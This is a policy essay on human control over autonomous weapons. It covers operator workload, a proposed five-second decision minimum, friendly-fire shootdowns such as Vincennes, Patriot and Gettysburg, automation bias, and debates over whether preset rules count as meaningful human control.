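Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how changes in the number of drones affect operators in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to say what colour it had been. Adding or removing a few drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but people did worse after a jump of eight or more. After a small drop in numbers, they tended to report a higher workload than if the number had been the same all along.

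Spotting a missing coloured dot is very different from judging a target, and the viewers were members of the public who took part online. The result is still relevant to the naval example, where the number of threats may go from none to eight in a moment. Hunt and colleagues also say that a universal limit on the number of robots per person is impractical, because it depends on the task, the display and how the robots behave. A law that allowed, say, twenty drones per operator would be too strict for some missions and too loose for others.

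### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, ARI asked the US Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

ARI argues that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, that their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds, and that extra time then helps less and less. It cites a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them, and a Canadian military report on telling friend from foe. The driving study is a doubtful guide to targeting because a driver looks at a familiar kind of scene and mainly needs to know where the other cars are, while an officer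 may need to know what an object is and who is near it.

ARI's account of the Patriot battery gives another reason to doubt that five seconds is enough. In one of the battery's accidental attacks on friendly aircraft in Iraq, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. ARI concludes that with so little time, it hardly matters whether the system is in automatic or manual mode. That time included the machine's share of the work, so it is not directly comparable with five seconds kept for a person, but it suggests that five seconds is very little. ARI itself describes five seconds as the lower end of what is workable and no guarantee of real oversight.

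What a person can check in five seconds depends on the target. In the naval example, an officer could read a track's speed and height, which might be enough to rule out an airliner, because no airliner flies at twice the speed of sound just above the waves. The officer could not call the aircraft's crew, or find out which sensors had contributed to the track and whether they all relied on the same identity report. If the speed and height were wrong, the officer would probably not discover it in five seconds.

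In the ground example, five seconds would be enough to look at one picture of one vehicle. An operator might notice that a supposed missile launcher is a lorry with a crane. Judging whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive takes longer, because the operator needs to look at the surroundings and watch the road for a while. Operators are also more tempted to trust the software's label when they have less time, a tendency known as automation bias.

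The rule fits neither example well. Five seconds could be useful at sea, but missile defences are the systems most likely to be exempt. The rule would apply to attacks on ground vehicles, but there an operator with a working link can usually take much longer than five seconds, and should do so. If the link fails, no operator can have the required five seconds, so the commander would need a waiver before launch. In a war with constant jamming, waivers could become routine.

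Much would also depend on how Congress wrote the rule. If each of eight missiles required five seconds, the officer would need 40 seconds and have only 25. If five seconds were enough for the whole group, each missile would get about 0.6 seconds. Congress would also have to decide what happens when the time runs out. ARI wants human approval to be the norm, but a system that fired after five seconds unless a person stopped it would also give that person five seconds to decide.

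The best argument for ARI's proposal is that anyone who wanted to leave a person less than five seconds to decide would have to justify it. They would need to claim an exemption or sign a waiver, and Congress would be told about the waivers. Pentagon policy already requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the policy sets no minimum time for a decision. A five-second minimum would also give testers something definite to measure. To protect the operator's judgment as well, the rule would need to count the seconds separately for each target and limit how many targets one person reviews in an hour. Without the hourly limit, a system could comply with the rule while an operator reviewed 720 targets an hour at five seconds each.

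## What human approval and veto have been worth in practice

An officer who has several minutes to decide can still shoot down an airliner. In 1988 the captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of an approaching aircraft and deciding to fire. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, and the ship's two missiles killed all 290 people on board. The captain had slightly more time than the officers in the naval example have with the surveillance aircraft's help. Official investigators of this case and two later ones reconstructed what people knew before the shots and how they could have used that knowledge.

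### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, but the captain, Will Rogers, had to approve the missile launch. Aegis recorded its own data and the buttons operators pressed, so investigators could compare the recordings with the crew's memories. The sequence below comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

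| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft climbing from Bandar Abbas with a civilian identification code | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | The frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft under the number 4131, which replaced Vincennes's own number, 4474 | Sides aimed a fire-control radar at it |
| 06:50 | Civilian code only, about 6,000 feet | An operator reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
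| 06:51 | Climbing past 7,000 feet; a British ship used 4474 for a friendly jet over 100 miles away | One man jumped up and told the captain it might be an airliner; the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this |
| 06:52 | Still climbing, about 20 nautical miles away | The captain held fire; some operators believed the aircraft was descending |
| 06:53 | Above 11,000 feet | The captain of Sides judged it no threat; Rogers decided to fire |
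| 06:54 | Above 12,000 feet, at about 380 knots | Rogers turned the firing key, and the missiles hit 38 seconds later |

The F-14 report probably arose because an operator forgot to move a setting. The operator had selected the airliner on the display, but the equipment that read identification codes kept receiving signals from near the airport for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Others repeated the report, and someone added an F-14 label to the large shared screen, which spread the mistake to everyone using it.

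Investigators found it harder to explain why several people remembered the airliner descending, as an attacking aircraft might. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which stress led the crew to fit the evidence to the attack they expected. They also thought an operator might have read out distances that others heard as altitudes.

Another possible explanation is that the captain, Rogers, asked a sensible question about the airliner but received accurate data on a different aircraft. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, reports that he asked about 4474, the airliner's old track number. The crew correctly answered that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, but the number now referred to an American jet approaching its carrier.

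The official investigators concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred, because track number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. That does not rule out Cox's account, which concerns the reuse of 4474. The recordings give his account some support. About two minutes before the shot, an operator on Vincennes briefly called up 4474 while the jet with that number was flying at 448 knots, and another operator later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 knots. But several people at separate consoles remembered the airliner descending, and there is no record that they had all looked up the old number.

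Roberts compared the rival explanations in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992) and concluded that nobody may ever know which is right. Rogers favoured a technical cause and quoted Navy medical staff who found it "highly implausible" that five people had all misread their displays in the same way. As the captain, he had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, though this does not make it wrong.

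It is also uncertain whether correct reports would have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought neither the F-14 label nor the altitude had been decisive. Without the label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe believed Captain Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. But the investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system.

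If Crowe was right, much of the decision was made before the flight, when someone wrote the standing order that had the crew label an unknown aircraft from that coast an assumed enemy. The airliner then had to prove it was harmless. Vincennes sent repeated radio warnings, but none on the frequencies that air traffic controllers used, according to Cox. A sailor also checked the airline timetable but failed to spot the flight, partly because it was 27 minutes late.

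Rogers had told his superiors that he would shoot at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he waited longer. He spent the extra time listening to more reports from the same crew. He had no better way to check them, since the large screens in front of him could not show altitude as it changed.

Sides, about 18 miles away, had a better check on the aircraft's identity. Its captain, David Carlson, had aimed fire-control radar at the aircraft, partly to see how it would react. A fighter's crew would probably have detected the radar and responded, but this aircraft kept climbing steadily and showed no sign of a fighter's own radar. Cox writes that Carlson concluded it was an airliner but did not tell Vincennes, because he assumed that the more advanced ship had a better picture. The network that shared the track between the ships did not convey his doubt about its label.

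### The Patriot batteries of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

The attacks were authorised largely on the basis of these classifications. The batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and they had no general role in shooting down aircraft. An operator who knew the object was an aircraft would therefore have had little reason to let the system fire.

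The systems that should have told the batteries which aircraft were friendly often failed. The coded identification signal "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war. Information from other radars did not reliably reach the batteries either, because the communication links and the means of matching tracks were missing. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak. The Board often had too little data to establish an exact cause, so its public summary does not show which missing report would have prevented which death.

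The operators had few reasons to doubt the software, because the system ran largely automatically and the Army had trained them to trust it. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but during 30 days of war the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Real missiles were so rare that if the software mistook just one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would produce about eight false alarms, almost as many as the nine real ones.

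In the accidental attack that ARI described, the operator had less than ten seconds before impact and could have used a veto well only if they already had a reason for doubt. Weak communication links and training to trust the system made that unlikely.

The same batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board still recommended more operator control, but said this would require new software, displays and training.

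### USS Gettysburg's attack on American jets

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the aircraft for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen.

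Hours earlier, at about 5 p.m. GMT, the carrier had launched strikes on Yemen, according to the Navy investigation reported by Air Force Times (2025). About an hour later, Link 16, the data link between the ships and jets, failed for some three hours. The Houthis counterattacked sooner than expected, and commanders switched some returning strike jets to defending the fleet. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to voice concern.

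By 11:25 p.m. GMT, people on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled the two approaching jets "unknown". The identification system should have shown that the jets were friendly, but it was not working properly, and the people on watch did not know this. They probably took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence that the jets were not friendly, when the fault was in their own equipment.

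The crew had less information than usual from other sensors. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead had problems. The identification system had also intermittently failed to match replies with tracks from CEC, the Navy's sensor-sharing network, so a jet could have sent the correct reply without the ship attaching it to the right track.

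A Navy officer told reporters that the identification fault existed across the fleet, not just on Gettysburg, so a second cruiser might have confirmed the wrong identification.

The people who realised that the missiles were being fired at friendly aircraft could do little to stop it. The first jet's crew saw the missile launch and initially thought it was heading for a drone. When it turned towards them, they had only seconds to eject. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on what the display had shown as a missile, and then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". But the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

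The second shot came about a minute after the first, so even a prompt order might have been too late to prevent it. Scharre and Horowitz had warned that supervisors of automatic defences might be able to prevent only the next mistake. On Gettysburg, where people approved the shots, they did not prevent even the next mistake. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. The public accounts do not explain why, so we cannot credit an alert officer.

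Investigators concluded that the broken equipment did not excuse the captain. They found that enough information had been available to show that the decision to shoot was wrong, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blamed a lack of joint training, of cohesion, and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that crew members speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a superior is making a mistake.

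Gettysburg had been with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days, although it was in charge of the group's air defence. It also took no part in planning that day's strikes. A crew that had followed the plan from the start might have known which jets were still in the air, even without Link 16. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis faults and begun 15 training initiatives.

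More such losses occurred in 2026, but their causes are less clear. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March, local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) by CENTCOM, the US command for the region. All six crew members survived. On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. That finding is preliminary (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). CENTCOM's statements do not establish what part software played in either case.

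### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not warn them.

The Patriot case fits the first pattern best, since the Army had taught operators to trust software that was wrong. Gettysburg is closer to the second, because the crew relied on identification equipment that had failed without their knowledge. Vincennes fits neither well. The ship's system had the right altitude and code, but the crew acted on something else. Carlson's silence on Sides perhaps comes closest to automation bias in that case. He had not seen Vincennes's picture but deferred to it because it came from better equipment.

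Experiments can show how common automation bias is in a way that accidents cannot, because investigators rarely examine the days when people trusted a machine and it was right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to point out an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Students with the aid also sometimes followed its wrong advice when accurate gauges contradicted it.

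The difference of 38 percentage points is large, but it applies only to events the aid missed. An aid that catches many events people would overlook could still reduce total mistakes. Students at a simulator are also a poor stand-in for a trained crew under fire, who know the equipment better but have much more to fear from waiting.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a task closer to military work. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to rely on it too much, while those who knew the least were slightly inclined to distrust it. The bias levelled off among people who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to a new system could lead operators to trust it too much, although the participants were members of the public and no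 lives depended on their answers.

Neither experiment tested an officer who has to approve one target after another for hours. The Cipher Brief essay that warned of rubber-stamping under that load recommends that software show its reasons and its confidence for each target. That could help an analyst find a weak identification, but analysts may also trust the confidence score without checking it. A fair test would secretly include known mistakes among the targets and count how many the analysts catch with and without the score.

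### Mistakes without automation, and refusals that were right

People also misidentify targets when they make the decision to fire themselves. In 1987 an Iraqi pilot mistakenly attacked the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. In 2003 an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Pilots use electronic aids, but in neither case did a machine choose the target and fire by itself.

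The attack on Stark also shows the danger of holding fire, since the frigate never shot at the aircraft that hit it. Afterwards, the US Navy stressed to its captains that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot first. Rogers had Stark in mind a year later, and the lesson pushed him towards the opposite mistake.

The Vincennes shootdown supports a better argument for automation than its defenders usually make. A program that compared the airliner's transponder code and altitude with the crew's reports could have shown a warning that they disagreed, without needing authority to fire or to refuse. But it could not have established what the aircraft was, because Aegis could not identify aircraft types and a fighter can also send a civilian code.

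People have also been right to reject a machine's warning. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty when a satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. He reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov had relevant knowledge that the system did not use, though his sensor data was no better.

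The day before Vincennes fired, the cruiser USS Halsey warned two Iranian aircraft by radio near the Strait of Hormuz, and they turned away. Such successes rarely lead to a long investigation, so the public record probably makes human judgment look worse than it is.

### When a person can change the outcome

A veto is worth very little unless the officer has a reason to reject one target and not another. Suppose software labels 100 tracks as missiles, but five are actually aircraft. An officer who rejects five tracks at random will, on average, save 0.25 aircraft and let 4.75 missiles through. An officer who also rejects five, but has good separate evidence, might save four aircraft and let one missile through.

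The separate evidence has to come from a different source from the original mistake. Carlson got it by aiming a radar at the aircraft and watching for a reaction, and Petrov by thinking about how a war would start. Rogers received reports from many people, but the F-14 reports seem to have grown largely from one misread code. In the naval example, the captain of the second ship might ask the surveillance aircraft's crew what they can see without first telling them that the track is a missile, because they may simply agree if told.

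Time helps if someone uses it to get evidence from a second source. Ten seconds was far too little for a Patriot operator to call another unit. Vincennes had enough time for a short exchange with Sides, but it never took place. Extra minutes are less useful if a ship has no working link to anyone who knows better. To find out whether its officers have enough time, a navy should therefore measure how long it takes to get an answer from a second source, as well as to press a button.

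Training has to include failures of the system itself. A crew that has practised with a broken identification system is more likely to ask whether an aircraft is not transmitting or the ship is failing to receive its signal. Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as a lasting ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces, and regard passive monitoring as insufficient. But crews can lose that ability within weeks if they never practise it together.

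The person with the evidence also needs to be able to stop the shot. On Vincennes, someone told the captain that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the discussion ended with a raised hand. On the night of the Gettysburg shots, a staff lawyer saw friendly markings, but somebody else had to give the order to stop. One remedy would be to let anyone on watch call a temporary halt, which only the captain could lift, after hearing the reason. This would be dangerous with a missile 20 seconds away, so a ship might allow it only while there was still time for a later shot.

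In the ground example, a halt would do much less harm, because the munitions can circle while people check. But an operator who spots a civilian lorry needs to be able to stop all twelve munitions, not only the one whose picture is on the screen.

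## Whether rules set in advance amount to human control

When an operator lacks the time or the radio link to judge a target, the only human contribution may be the rules loaded before the mission. Some officials and scholars think such rules can be enough for human control, because a weapon that follows them only carries out what people have already decided. Whether they are right depends partly on which of several rival standards for human control is used.

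### What each standard requires

*Meaningful human control* is the best-known standard, although even its supporters disagree about what it requires, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in *Killer Robots* (2013), which lists three requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who plan and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

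Article 36 applied these requirements to each individual attack. One attack can include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon makes several attacks that each need separate, timely consideration. The group wrote that nobody expects a weapon to operate without a person setting some parameters, but that "that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Two months later, a British minister told Parliament that a few defensive systems could operate automatically but that a person always set their parameters, which was much the same assurance that Article 36 had found insufficient (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

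Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, proposed a version closer to military practice. Operators have to make conscious decisions, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Designers have to test the weapon, and armed forces have to train its operators, well enough to make control effective. In their example, a person who fires every shot, but does so by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, has no meaningful control. However, the standard does not require that anyone be able to recall a weapon after launch.

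In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. *Tracking* means that the system, including its operators, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and would respond differently if the facts were different. For example, it should report children near a target if, and only if, they are there. *Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that they may rightly be held to account for what it does. Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of attack. Meeting both does not guarantee good behaviour, because a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may be fully in control of it.

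The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, told the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself (United Nations, 2026). The delegate said people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment differs from control, as several delegates explained at a consultation described in Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025). Judgment is deciding whether, when and how to use a weapon, while control is the means of limiting what the weapon then does.

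The American standard has lacked a clear definition, so it is hard to tell whether a weapon meets it (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had repeated its 2012 wording without clearing up the ambiguity. The Pentagon's directive does add more specific duties, including realistic testing and training.

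### The argument for control in advance

The argument that preset rules are enough has four premises:

1. People wrote every rule that the machines follow.
2. Those people could foresee what the group would do under the rules.
3. To choose a rule is to choose each of its applications.
4. Conditions at impact match those that people assumed, or someone can stop the attack.

If all four are true, people decided each engagement, even if nobody was watching when it happened.

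Israel's delegate made a similar argument to the expert group in 2026, saying that people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to switch it on. The scholar Roorda, whose work Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, also argues that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before launch. In Roorda's view, a human decision explains the result whether the weapon behaves as the commander intended or the commander was wrong to use it in those circumstances. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, argues instead that a person must decide close in time to each attack.

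Roorda is right that people can control an event without acting close to the time it happens. Someone who sets an alarm clock controls when it rings, even though they are asleep. But that person knows what the clock will do and when, whereas the commander in the ground example does not know which vehicles the twelve munitions will find, or when.

### Who wrote the rules

The claim that people wrote every rule is most plausible for older software, in which a programmer typed in each condition. With a trained neural network, people choose the examples and the training produces the rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. No one had written a rule about snow, but the program did well only because most of the wolves had snow behind them. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. The munitions'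 recognition software could similarly depend on whether a vehicle is standing on bare earth, without its makers knowing.

Even when people wrote all the rules, different people usually wrote different ones. An engineer may have set the confidence threshold, a planner the value of each target, and a commander the area and duration. An attack on a particular vehicle depends on all of these choices, but perhaps nobody involved knew about all of them. This is a problem for tracing, which requires at least one person who both understands the system and accepts being answerable for it.

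A commander can complete every check in a procedure for using an autonomous weapon without being able to judge what is being checked. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off immediately.

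Rules also have gaps. Suppose the crew of an air-defence vehicle hears the munitions, climbs out and surrenders. The vehicle may still be a lawful target, but the crew no longer is. An operator watching by video could wait until the crew had walked away. If the people who wrote the rules left out surrender, the munition dives anyway.

Even a programmer who thought of surrender would find it hard to write a rule for it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the law recognises no single way to surrender. Some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to negotiate. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a weapon and raising both hands may look much like one preparing to shoot. It would be easier to write a rule that holds fire whenever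 the camera detects people outside the vehicle. This rule would spare some crews who are still fighting, but the software would not have to interpret gestures.

### Foreseeing what the group will do

The ICRC asks users to make sure before activation that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee. This is demanding, but a commander who has checked that the worst possible strike would be lawful does not need to predict exactly which munition will hit which vehicle.

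Checking only the expected plan is not enough, as the loss of half the group shows. Suppose that two of the twelve munitions carry small warheads, which the commander intends for vehicles near the civilian road. If the enemy shoots down six munitions at random, there is a 23% chance that both of the small ones are among them. The remaining six then divide up the targets again, and one with a large warhead takes the vehicle beside the road because the vehicle still has a high value. No rule forbids this strike, but the commander never considered it.

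The commander could have prevented it by forbidding large warheads within a set distance of the road. More generally, if every munition is acceptable against every permitted vehicle in every permitted place, it does not matter which munitions are lost. Planners can check this condition before launch, although they may have to give up some useful attacks to meet it.

Testing can also help, but rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a dangerous pattern appears once in 1,000 missions, three flight tests, as many as Golden Horde had, would miss it 99.7% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 missions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can run that many in simulation, but a simulation includes only the situations its programmers thought of.

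Some swarms may be too unpredictable for rules set in advance to work. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may show *emergent behaviour*, patterns that arise from the interaction of many units and that nobody programmed into any of them. Users could then predict the swarm's behaviour only as a set of probabilities. The ICRC concludes that machine-learning weapons of this kind would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful everywhere.

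Uncertainty about where a weapon will strike does not by itself rule out human control, because gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land. But they can measure a shell's scatter on a range, and the enemy's behaviour hardly changes it. A swarm that reacts to its surroundings may behave completely differently when the enemy does something new. The test of control should therefore be whether anyone can set a reliable limit on the worst that the swarm might do. Engineers could do this for some swarms by adding simple limits that the learned software cannot override, such as a fixed boundary.

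#### When two automated systems meet

The enemy may have automated systems too. Suppose its air-defence vehicles automatically drive to the nearest cover when they detect a munition, and the nearest cover is a line of trees along the civilian road. The munitions follow the vehicles. Each side's rules make sense separately, but together they move the fighting from open fields to the road, which neither side's planners intended.

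The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems, including the enemy's, among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. The commander's staff can test the twelve munitions thousands of times, but they do not have the enemy's software, and the enemy can change it the night before the munitions are used.

Two systems can also escalate. If each answers every incoming shot with two of its own, one accidental shot leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth reply consists of 1,024 shots. At five seconds per reply, this takes less than a minute. Real systems would run out of ammunition first, but two rules that each look moderate can still be disastrous together. The ground example has a limit because the commander sent only twelve munitions. A network that can call on more weapons automatically has no such limit unless someone adds one.

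Human enemies are unpredictable too, and no commander has ever foreseen a whole battle, as a defender of preset rules could point out. But commanders can usually reconsider as a battle develops. If machines exchange fire before anyone can reconsider, planners need much better foresight than they did in earlier wars.

### Choosing a rule and choosing its results

The claim that choosing a rule means choosing its applications is the least convincing of the four. Suppose the enemy has borrowed civilian lorries to carry soldiers to the front, and the commander adds that type of lorry to the list of permitted targets. In the fifth minute, one of these lorries is full of soldiers. By the twenty-fifth, the soldiers have got out, the army has returned the lorry, and its owner is driving it home, but its type is still on the list.

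The lorry is a military objective only while the army uses it, as the ICRC explains. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a similar example of a bus that carries troops but returns to civilian use before a strike. The vehicle may look the same on camera after its use changes. A munition that hits the lorry in the twenty-fifth minute has applied its rule correctly, because the rule covers that type of lorry. If choosing a rule means choosing each of its applications, the commander chose to attack a civilian on the way home.

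The commander chose to risk this outcome, which may be just as blameworthy as choosing it but is a different decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a related point about someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person has to answer for the result and cannot blame the coin, but nobody would say that the person chose heads. Likewise, a commander who chooses a rule can be answerable for every strike without having decided each one.

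The choice of rule may itself be unlawful. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to switch on a weapon when civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, even if the munitions happen to hit only soldiers.

The claim is much stronger when all the objects that fit a rule are alike in the ways that matter. In the naval example, an officer loses little by judging fast, low objects together. A captain who permits fire on anything that approaches at twice the speed of sound, 5 metres above the water, comes close to deciding about each missile. The rule about lorries is different because it leaves out who is using the lorry, which is the fact that matters.

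This is the main reason the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are usually lawful targets whatever they are doing. An air-defence vehicle belongs in this category, unlike a borrowed lorry. The restriction makes it more likely that the target will still be lawful when the munition strikes, but it does not protect people nearby.

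### When conditions change after launch

A check of the area before launch is useful only for as long as the area stays roughly the same. For moving civilians, a simple estimate is:

time for which the check is good = distance to the nearest civilian ÷ that civilian's speed

If the nearest bus is 5 kilometres from a vehicle and travels at 60 kilometres an hour, the check is valid for only five minutes of the 40-minute mission. To be sure before launch that no bus would reach the vehicle during the mission, the commander would have to know about all the traffic within 40 kilometres. In the naval example, an airliner at 900 kilometres an hour covers 75 kilometres in five minutes, so a captain who relies on empty airspace has to check it often. A rule based on speed and height avoids some of this difficulty because, if the track is accurate, an airliner that enters the area still does not fit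 the rule.

The fourth premise also allows for someone to stop the attack if conditions change, which requires a person who is watching, a working link and enough time. An attack must be called off once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, but this duty has little practical effect if the attack was authorised in advance and nobody is watching. The ICRC argues that instructions issued beforehand are therefore not sufficient precautions on their own. If an attacker could feasibly use another weapon that let a person intervene, the law may require the attacker to use it. That could apply to the ground example, where there is time for the munitions to wait.

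At the expert group's 2026 session, delegates disagreed about how far the duty to reconsider goes. Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation, since air-defence crews may face threats that arrive within seconds. Norway's delegate replied that this would not mean constant control, but that people must be able to apply a fresh judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one. On that view, a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but not always. Pakistan's delegate warned that a commander's good-faith belief that an attack would be lawful could replace the ability to restrain the weapon.

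Norway's answer fits both examples fairly well. The facts that justified switching on the automatic mode are unlikely to change during a missile attack lasting under a minute, but almost certain to change during a 40-minute search beside a road. Varella reports a stricter view from Human Rights Watch, that people should exercise control at the time of attack and "not long before". That is too strict for the naval example if it means a separate decision for every missile, but it is a sensible rule for the munitions.

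### Older weapons that strike without a final look

The best defence of preset rules is that armed forces have never had the control critics demand. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign for limits, said that commanders needed full awareness of the target area and a way to abort an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have attacked without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and could never call back a thrown rock. Gunners cannot stop a shell in flight, pilots fire homing missiles at distant aircraft on sensor data alone, and ships have used automatic defences for decades without much controversy.

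If these weapons are under human control, then control does not require a last look at the target. Horowitz and Scharre add that a standard most weapons have never met would be little help in identifying what is new about autonomous ones. Article 36 itself recognised that some existing weapons attack automatically, including shells with sensors that search for vehicles. Users of such weapons argue that they keep control by understanding the sensor and limiting where and for how long it operates.

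Critics of this defence reply that with older weapons, much less is usually left undecided at launch. Weapons can be roughly compared by multiplying the area in which each might strike by the length of time in which it might do so. The figures below are illustrative, except those for the ground example.

| Weapon | Area | Time | Area × time (km² × minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | Within 100 metres of the aim point | 30 seconds | 0.016 |
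| Homing missile | 1 km² | 1 minute | 1 |
| One anti-vehicle mine | 10 square metres | 1 year | 5 |
| 1,000 anti-vehicle mines | 10 square metres each | 1 year | 5,300 |
| Twelve munitions in the ground example | 100 km² | 40 minutes | 4,000 |
| Ship's defences in automatic mode | Within 20 kilometres | 10 minutes | 12,600 |

By this measure, the ground example leaves about 250,000 times as much undecided as the shell, and is much closer to a large minefield. The ship scores highest of all, which shows that area and time are not enough to judge a weapon. The number of civilians present also matters, as does whether they could fit the rule. Hardly any civilian object over the open sea flies like an anti-ship missile, but civilian lorries can easily look like military ones.

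States have repeatedly restricted mines, so mines are a poor precedent for leaving such weapons unrestricted. The ICRC traces these rules to 1907, when states agreed that certain naval mines had to become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1996 protocol required measures such as fencing and monitoring for landmines, and limited how long some of them could work. The following year, many states decided this was not enough for mines triggered by people and banned them. The treaty on cluster munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each submunition can detect and engage a single target and has ways to destroy and deactivate itself. States have therefore already used limits on time, place and number to regulate weapons that strike without a final human check.

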